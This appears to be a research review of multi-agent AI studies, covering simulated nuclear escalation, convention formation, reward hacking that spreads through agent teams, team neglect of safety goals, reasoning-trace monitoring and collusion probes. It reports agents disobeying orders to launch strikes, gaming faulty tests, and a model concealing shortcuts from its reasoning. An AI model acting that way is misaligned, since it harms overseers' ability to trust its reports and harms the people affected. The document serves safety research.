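| The rival is known to be peaceful | Holds back | Attacks |
| An attack seems 81% likely, but defences raise the victim's payoff from 0 to 2 | Holds back | Attacks |

The two kinds of country behave alike in the first situation, so a researcher can't tell from the attacks there which kind made them. To distinguish them, the researcher has to change what the agents know about each other or how much they lose if they are struck first.

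### Eight countries run by one model

The best-known early experiment is in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight agents each ran a country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All eight agents in a simulation used the same model. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), and ran ten simulations for each model in each situation. They scored each action, from −2 for a conciliatory one to 60 for a nuclear one, and added up each country's scores every turn to measure escalation.

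| Model | Violent actions, neutral start | Nuclear actions, neutral start | Average score, neutral start | Average score after an invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 | 20.0 |

GPT-4-Base lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its high rate of nuclear strikes suggests that this training matters a great deal.

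Every model built up its military from every starting point, which either mutual fear or hostile goals could explain. If fear were driving the violence, starting with an invasion should have increased it. With GPT-3.5, the share of violent actions fell from 2.0% to 0.6%. It rose with Llama-2-Chat, from 2.6% to 4.8%, though with ten runs each that could be chance. The choice of model changed the average escalation score much more than the starting event did.

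These results don't show whether fear or hostile goals caused the escalation, because the prompts supplied both. In the "neutral" situation, one country still wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means" and distrusted three of the others. When a GPT-3.5 agent launched a nuclear attack, it gave both motives: "to neutralize their nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region". Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

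Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that escalation may also come from the model that decides what happens after each move. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this in every simulation, so it can't easily explain the differences between the models tested, but it may have raised or lowered all their scores.

Later models have not reliably escalated less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who found similar risks in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not reduce these risks, and some agents disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

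### Nuclear crises between different models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against its own copy. Each player led a nuclear-armed country, and both chose their actions at the same time from 30 options. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with a full conventional assault at 80 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. The agents saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

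At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% the conflict reached threats against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases occurred when the simulation's random accidents escalated slightly less severe actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No agent chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The scoring helps explain this. In each turn, the country that took the more severe action generally gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so there was no peace that both would prefer to winning. The spiral model applies only if such a peace exists, because it describes two sides that would both rather not fight. Payne's rules in effect gave each agent a hostile goal, so the high rate of nuclear use doesn't show that the models would have had one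 otherwise.

But the rules don't explain the differences between models. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the highest action was 850 when Claude played against Gemini, 575 when GPT-5.2 played against Claude, and 125 when GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself. Each figure comes from one game, but the gaps are large.

Some of Claude's behaviour fits hostile goals better than fear. It beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline by escalating against a rival that usually signalled restraint and then showed it. According to the prompt for another game, a nuclear attack was imminent and whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude began that game by returning its forces to their original positions, and escalated only after Gemini had de-escalated. A player acting from fear would probably escalate while threatened and back down once its rival did.

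Payne also had the agents predict each other's next action, which directly measures fear. Gemini overestimated its rivals by an average of 55 points, as the spiral model would suggest. Claude overestimated its rivals by only 6 points, so exaggerating the threat can't explain its escalation. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by 43 points. Accurate predictions don't rule out fear, though, since a rival may really be about to attack.

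The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signals to strikes. This seems to count against the deterrence model, though not conclusively, because an agent that de-escalated also risked losing territory, and Payne doesn't report how often agents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

### What the deadlines changed

The deadlines had very different effects on the three models.

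| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 looked by far the safest model without a deadline, but it was as aggressive as the others with one. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this. Payne also concludes that the actors' characteristics mattered more than structural incentives. But a deadline is part of the rules, so the change in GPT-5.2 is evidence that structure matters too. The deadline's effect seems to depend on the model, since it had almost no effect on the other two.

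Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios. The games with deadlines used different stories, some of which practically recommended nuclear weapons. In one, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, "all options must be considered". The scenario about mining rights is more informative, because the only stakes in its prompt were economic and technological. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win all the rights. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there, and its highest actions were 450 and 725. In one of them, it was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon to avoid losing, so fear of attack was probably not the main reason.

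### A game with two moves

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, removed almost all of the story. In each period, agents chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes. Attacking a peaceful rival was best, followed by peace, then a war that both sides started, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst. The games lasted up to ten periods, but the agents didn't normally know this. Chupilkin tested four models in four versions of the game, with 20 runs of each combination and copies of one model in every game. This is a crossed experiment, which the pricing studies lacked. His figures give these rates of war:

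| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

In the basic game, the outcome depended almost entirely on which model was used. But when the agents knew that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, whichever model was used. Many agents reasoned backwards from the last period, when attacking is better whatever the rival does. Since both should attack then, holding back in the ninth period gains nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier period.

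The models may have behaved differently partly because they read the rules differently. The basic prompt didn't say whether payoffs added up over the periods. A Sonnet agent wrote of a continuing stream of second-best outcomes, which makes peace valuable, while a GPT-5 agent wanted to avoid the worst outcome in the first period. The two agents could have interpreted the same ranking of outcomes differently without one being more hostile.

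Chupilkin attributes the extra wars among three agents to greater vulnerability, but some of the increase would occur even if no agent became more fearful, because a third agent is one more that might attack. With GPT-5 Mini, two agents avoided war in 25% of games, as they would if each independently held back half the time. Three such agents would avoid war in 12.5% of games, so the war rate would rise from 75% to 87.5%. The actual rate was 95%, which is only one or two games more. The increase for Sonnet is better evidence for Chupilkin's explanation, because its agents never attacked in the basic game.

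When agents could send messages, the number of first-period wars fell from 51 to 33. Promises of peace can't have caused this drop by reassuring the agents who received them, because agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent. The agents may have expected the channel to help them cooperate later, or its mention may have made the whole game sound more cooperative. Since nearly all wars began in the first period, the effect of messages is weak evidence that fear caused the wars. It would be stronger evidence if reading the promises had prevented them, because a promise of peace should reassure a frightened agent but doesn't make a hostile agent's target less attractive.

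Chupilkin used the same ranking of outcomes throughout, and that ranking makes attack attractive to both a hostile agent and a frightened one. If the agents had the payoffs of the security-seeking country above, knowing when the game ends would not force them into war, because holding back is the best response to a peaceful rival even in the last period. Running the game with those payoffs would therefore have shown more about the agents' motives.

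### Goals that come from the game

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a bitter border dispute. At first, the players set their own aims, and the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, which should have increased Blue's fear, but the countries again avoided war. Nuclear use came only when Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

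This points to hostile goals rather than fear, because the rivalry and the weapons alone weren't enough to cause escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't separate the possible causes. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson treat the objective as part of the game's structure, though it could equally count as the agent's goal. Either way, whoever wrote the objective could remove it without retraining the model.

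RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also reports limited escalation. The simulations it describes mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and nuclear use was usually limited.

### Escalation learned from texts

Agents may also escalate because they imitate their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar bias but did not test it.

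Imitation can coexist with fear or hostility, and it explains the fear if a model learned from these texts to expect attacks. But if an agent is only continuing a familiar story, its behaviour should change when the wording changes but not when the payoffs do. League and Dawson saw something like this in Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

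Payne doubts that Cold War stories drove the results, because three models given the same material behaved very differently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since models can differ in their training texts and later training. Chupilkin's experiment shows that agents can start wars without a crisis story, although they may have been imitating game theory textbooks instead.

In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) changed only the names of the countries between versions of the same scenario. In one scenario, an enemy was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to stop it was a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy was Chinese, 21 of 32 when it was fictional and none of 32 when it was American. When Fitoussi swapped the countries' roles and changed nothing else, Claude struck China in 10 of 12 cases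 when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

The described threat was the same for both countries, so it can't explain this difference. The model's associations with the names probably explain it, although those associations could be learned preferences about nationalities rather than copied stories. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. Each case was also a single decision, with no rival that could respond.

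### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the rival, the information and the payoffs separately while also comparing models.

| Study | Rival | Information about the rival | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Always copies | Changed only through the starting event | Not varied |
| Payne | Varied | Changed only along with the scenario | Changed only along with the scenario |
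| Chupilkin | Always copies | Messages added | Not varied |
| League and Dawson | Not varied separately | Not varied separately | Weapons, then an objective, added |
| Fitoussi | Only the country's name varied | Not varied | Not varied |

League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying whether players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. This would help explain why their results differ from Payne's, but it would not test for fear, because it leaves out what the players know about each other and how much a player loses by being struck first.

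A fuller experiment could use four versions of the security dilemma. In every version, each side would get 6 points from peace and 2 from a war that both started.

| | Victim of a one-sided attack gets 0 | Victim of a one-sided attack gets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking a peaceful rival brings 8** | Gain and fear both favour attack | Only gain favours attack |
| **Attacking a peaceful rival brings 4** | Only fear favours attack | Neither favours attack |

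Chupilkin's ranking matches the top left version. Attacks in the top right version would show that agents pursue what the rules reward, so the hostile goal could come from the game. An agent that attacked in the bottom right version would have another reason, such as a hostile goal of its own, a story it was imitating or a misunderstanding of the rules.

The researchers would also truthfully tell some agents that the rival is a program that never attacks, tell others that it is a program that attacks at once, and tell the rest nothing. In the bottom left version, an agent that attacks out of fear should stop once it is told that its rival is peaceful. To test for imitation, the researchers would run every game both in plain language and as a nuclear crisis, with identical payoffs. Four models, four sets of payoffs, three kinds of information and two wordings make 96 combinations. With 20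 runs of each, that is 1,920 games, six times as many as Chupilkin ran.

An agent might not believe what it is told about its rival. The researchers could check by asking it, before it chooses, how likely the rival is to attack. In the bottom left version, fear justifies an attack only if the agent puts that likelihood above 50%, so an agent that answers 10% and still attacks is not acting on fear. Since the question might make an agent more suspicious, some of the games should leave it out.

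## Whether tests of single agents predict what groups do

Developers usually test a model with one user and no other agents. Researchers who suspect that harm comes from the interaction structure often compare how an agent behaves alone with how several copies of it behave in a group. If the agent behaves well alone and badly in the group, they conclude that the interaction caused the harm, since the model was the same both times. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone.

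That conclusion depends on what the solo test covered. An agent in a group meets circumstances that an ordinary solo test leaves out, such as reading another agent's code or being in the minority. An agent that copies whatever other agents do without being penalized has that disposition even when it is alone. The difference between the solo result and the group's behavior may then mean only that a more complete solo test was needed to predict what the group did.

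### How a naming game creates a preference

The word-matching experiment that the agents may have recognised from their training is a version of the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each round, two agents try to choose the same word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave each agent a record of its last five rounds that listed its own word, its partner's word and the points. After every round, the program added the result to both agents' records and picked the next pair.

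Populations of up to 200 agents settled on one word. In one version, agents could choose only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with an empty record chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet populations of these agents agreed on M more often than on Q.

The preference first appears in an agent's third round. By then its record contains two earlier rounds, and the agent reacts to them differently depending on the letter.

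| The agent's first two rounds | Switches from Q to M | Switches from M to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, with a change of letter in between | 85% | 45% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 94% | 84% |

These agents are more likely to give up Q than M. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, they choose M in 56% of third rounds. If every agent chose at that rate, 32% of pairs would match on M and 19% on Q. Agents almost always repeat a letter they have just matched on, so M's lead grows each round until no agent uses Q.

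The agents were therefore unbiased only in their first choice. Knowing how coordination games work gives no reason to prefer M, so Barrie and Törnberg's suspicion that agents recognise the game doesn't explain the bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their reply that the strength and direction of the bias also differ from model to model.

### What the size of the group changes

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meanings. The researchers found that a group could amplify its members' initial preference, reverse it, or create a preference where the members had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to agree on "gay". The researchers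 use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between the group's choice and its members' initial choice, and they say that this isn't the same as a conflict with human values.

A reversal sounds mysterious, but a simple rule can produce one. Suppose agents with an empty record choose word X 60% of the time and word Y otherwise. They repeat any word that has just matched. After a mismatch, an agent that played X always switches to Y, while an agent that played Y switches to X only half the time. If x is the share of a large group that chooses X in one round, the share in the next round is

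x² + ½ · x(1 − x) = x(1 + x)/2.

The share of agents playing X in the next round is the share that matched on X plus half of the share that played Y and met X. In a very large group that starts at 60%, the share falls to 48%, then 36%, then 24%, and X eventually disappears. When only two of the same agents play, they agree on X 36% of the time, because X survives if both happen to choose it in the first round.

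The real models behaved in a similar way. GPT-4o agents that had to choose between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. In small populations an early accident can decide the result, but in large ones accidents average out. How large a population has to be before the same word always wins varied enormously, from two agents for one model and word pair to about 10,000 for another. (Large Llama populations never agreed at all on two of the pairs.)

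The number of agents is part of the interaction structure, so this effect is structural, like the price change when sellers were added to a market. But the model also mattered. Populations running on Qwen or Phi agreed on "her", and those running on GPT-4o or Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models had almost identical first preferences.

### Predicting a group from one agent's responses

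Flint and colleagues also tested single agents much more thoroughly. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five rounds can have 1,365 different records. They gave each record to a single model and read off the probability that it would choose each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations without running the model again, and the results closely matched those of populations of live agents.

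A complete description of one agent's responses, together with the rules for pairing agents, was enough to predict the group outcome, even though the first-choice test failed. The outcome was still hard to guess without running the simulation or solving the equations, and in that sense it was weakly emergent.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, made a similar prediction with far fewer measurements. In their simulations, an agent reads which of two opinions every other agent holds and then states its own. Let m run from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the curve

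P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so a solo test would show that it favours that opinion. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 8% of the time. A large group that starts with this majority will keep it, and the share holding the first opinion will settle at about 6%, even though every member favours that opinion when the group is evenly split. If h were 0.4, the group would gradually shift to the first opinion.

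De Marzo and colleagues calculated which groups would get stuck on an opinion their agents didn't favour and which would recover. They tested the predictions by starting groups with 95% of agents holding that opinion, and the predictions were correct. For Gemma 3 27B, a group can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The researchers conclude that aligning individual agents gives no guarantee about the group, which is true if "aligned" refers to an agent's leaning when no other agent has an opinion. But their forecast uses two numbers that describe a single agent's behaviour.

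But even a very accurate average over single agents can fail to predict what a group will do. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete, and each agent's prompt contained a number. The agents in a group all saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. Agents running on the model Sol chose resource A almost equally often in the two conditions, in 160 and 158 of 216 requests. However, none of the 24 groups with a common number completed every job, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did.

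For example, suppose that two thirds of the numbers lead an agent to choose A and the rest lead it to choose something else. If all nine agents in a group share a number, either all of them choose A or none do. If their numbers are mixed, about six choose A. The overall share of agents choosing A is two thirds in both cases, but only the mixed groups spread their requests. The difference comes from the structure, since the researchers changed neither the model nor any prompt. Predicting it requires knowing how an agent responds to each number and which agents receive which number.

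### How cheating spreads

The largest set of solo and group comparisons concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, each experiment with its design and predictions registered beforehand. Agents received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

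Vaid found that 7% of agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, however, 33% of the team agents cheated when the record was still empty, so no teammate could have influenced them. Vaid traced this part of the gap to a sentence, found only in the teams' instructions, saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Comparing results from several of the experiments shows how much of the group's behaviour a single agent displays when it gets the same text.

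| What a gpt-5.6-luna agent has in front of it | Agents that cheat |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, without the acceptance sentence | 6% |
| The task and the acceptance sentence, with no team | 44% |
| A record planted by the researcher, with an accepted cheat | 96% |
| The record of a live team, with an accepted cheat | 94% |

The problems differed somewhat between experiments, so small differences mean little. But the agent in the fourth row had no live teammates. It read a file that Vaid had prepared, and it cheated about as often as agents in real teams. In another condition, Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents still repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. So most of the effect doesn't require the agent to believe it has a teammate.

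Vaid emphasises that identical models behaved differently alone and with others. More exactly, the planted records suggest that these agents are disposed to cheat when they see that a cheat has worked. They are partly responding to permission, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. They also seem to be responding to seeing a method that works, because 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had read the cheat and, in nearly every case, rejected it.

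Not every model has this disposition. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Claude models can still copy cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten examples of code from an agent that had learned to cheat in training, mostly by adding a file that makes failed tests appear as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Vaid found the opposite order between the two companies' models, though the model versions and the tricks differed too. Hu and colleagues add that an agent may also fail to copy a cheat because it can't work out how.

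A disposition of this kind still needs a trigger, which the group's structure can supply. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents 2% of the time. If those rates held, 30% of agents would cheat in a network where two thirds had a cheating neighbour, but only about 6% would where a tenth did. A designer can therefore reduce cheating by limiting who sees it, without changing how any agent responds to it. The task also matters, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem contained a cheat.

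Seeing an accepted cheat can affect an agent's behavior even after its team is gone. When agents that had seen one went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The model's weights did not change, so the lasting change was in the conversation history, which is part of the deployment.

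### Teams in which nobody checks the whole system

A team can also do harm by omission. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two of the goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to decide which of these to sacrifice, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, while a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14.

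Single agents put more weight on catching sepsis than teams of a manager and eight programmers, which put more weight on saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower than the single agent, the smallest gap of the five models tested. Measuring the gap on one task would therefore have been little help in predicting the gap on the other.

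Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one part of the system to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, and by that calculation they explain 84% of the gap.

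The figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Another language model identified the behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings. Runs in which the agents tested their program may also have differed from other runs in ways that nobody measured. The interventions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the teams' score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification raised it by 32. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap. The safety lead gained responsibility and the authority to act on it but no new tools, since all the programmers could already edit files in the shared workspace.

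The ordinary solo test again misses one of the model's dispositions. An agent with the whole project treats the patients' safety as part of its task, but the same model with only one module often treats it as someone else's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers often want agents to keep to an assigned task. A solo test could check for this disposition by giving one agent a single module, letting it discover that another module is missing patients, and recording whether it acts.

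### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings where users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Teams produced worse group results than the coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

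This comparison changes several things at once, because the coordinator is one agent instead of many, serves everyone instead of one person, and holds all the information. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues varied whether urgent patients explained everything in one call or over several. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team was 36 points behind the coordinator when the facts were spread over several calls and only 4 points behind when they came in one, so most of its problem was getting the facts to one agent. With Opus 5, the gap was 14 points with several calls and 12 with one. Its agents often had the facts they needed, but offered the patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

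New instructions changed this habit. Opus 5 teams were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, and their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. That was higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator had not received the new instructions, so it isn't clear that the team had become the better arrangement.

In another setting, personal assistants placed a shared order or booking. In at least 94% of cases, a user's special request had been sent to the assistant that completed the order, but that assistant had often not read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues tested a structural remedy by rerunning failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns respected the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule, so only the 27-point difference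 is evidence for the rule.

### Whether the agents were aligned beforehand

Researchers often summarise such results by saying that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews several of these studies, including De Marzo and colleagues', and objects that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies also use "aligned" in different senses. For De Marzo and colleagues, an aligned agent follows its own default opinion, whatever that is.

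The objection also applies to the cheating experiments. If an aligned agent is one that rarely cheats when working alone, Vaid's agents were fairly well aligned but their teams were not. If an aligned agent is one that follows the rule whatever its colleagues do, the agents were never aligned, and the planted record was enough to show this without a team. The second definition is closer to what an employer would want to know about a programmer. Großmann still thinks that good individual agents don't guarantee a good group. The experiment with redistributed numbers supports that view, because identical prompts led to different group results.

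The opposite danger is explaining every gap between single-agent tests and group behavior by a hidden disposition. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the disposition in single agents first and then predicting what the group will do, as Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues did. Großmann similarly asks researchers to set the standard of alignment in advance instead of inferring misalignment from a bad outcome.

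### What a fair comparison needs

A group also has more chances to cheat than a single agent. If each agent cheats 7% of the time regardless of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 agents cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. A team of 16 with at least one cheat in 69% of runs would therefore be no worse than 16 agents working separately, so it should be compared with 16 solo runs.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, make the same point about performance. They propose to measure the gain from collaboration as

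Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S,

where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can do with the same total budget of computing. Only a value above 1 counts as a benefit of working together. Their concern is that groups look better than they are because they use more resources. A shortage of computing can hardly explain the failures in *Worse Together*, though. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 teams whose agents could exchange messages took about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes), out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements combined, so these teams used more than the rest put together.

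The single agent and the team also need matching instructions, as the acceptance sentence in Vaid's first team experiment shows. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. Without that comparison, a team with a safety lead might have looked good only because its instructions mentioned safety.

Finally, the single agent should see the messages it would receive in the group. For the naming game with two words, researchers could try all 1,365 possible records. With ten words, the number of records rises to about ten billion, and agents that write free text can receive an unlimited variety of messages. Researchers would then have to record real groups and replay samples of their messages to single agents. A replay can test how an agent responds to one message, but not how the other agents would have answered that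 response. For a task with many rounds, researchers would therefore need to replay messages from several stages and then run some live groups to check the prediction.

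## Whether reasoning traces and activations reveal an agent's goal

Agents with different goals can behave identically, so researchers also look for goals inside the agent. They read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and measure its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

### Written reasoning

Written reasoning can suggest a goal that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models, which would have been hard to guess from its answers alone. Written reasoning can also help cause an agent's actions, as when editing a sentence in a pricing agent's plan changed the next price it set.

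But a model can consider something without acting on it. In some of OpenAI's examples, the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, while in others it thought about what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Someone who read only the model's thoughts about training could not have known which it would do.

A model can also act on something it never mentions. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the episode, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that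 the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. If shortcuts became 26% more common, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the omissions.

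This was a single run on a model that wasn't part of any product, so the figures may not carry over to other models. The direction of the change is still a good reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. It also means innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence if the developer has ever trained the model to produce it. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

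### From activations to a score

To train a probe for collusion, researchers collect messages from agents that collude and agents that don't, and record the model's activations as it writes each message. They rescale every activation so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, which gives each activation a weight. The agent's score is

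s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m,

where the z's are the rescaled activations and the w's are the weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If there were only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 1 and 2 would score 2.2, and an agent with activations of −1 and 0.5 would score −0.2. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer.

Nothing in this procedure tells the probe what collusion is. It finds whatever combination of activations best separates the two sets of messages.

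Since collusion involves several agents, the researchers also have to combine the agents' scores into one score for the group. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried five methods. The simplest takes the highest score. Another, designed for two colluders in a group of four, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted a method that doesn't need to know how many agents collude. It considers every possible group of suspects C, and calculates

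(average score in C − average score of the others) / √(1/|C| + 1/|others|),

where |C| is the number of suspects and |others| the number of remaining agents. The largest result is the group's score, and the group C that produced it becomes the list of suspects. The table applies the three methods to invented scores.

| Scores of the four agents | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two | Best group of suspects |
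|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8, naming two agents |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7, naming three agents |
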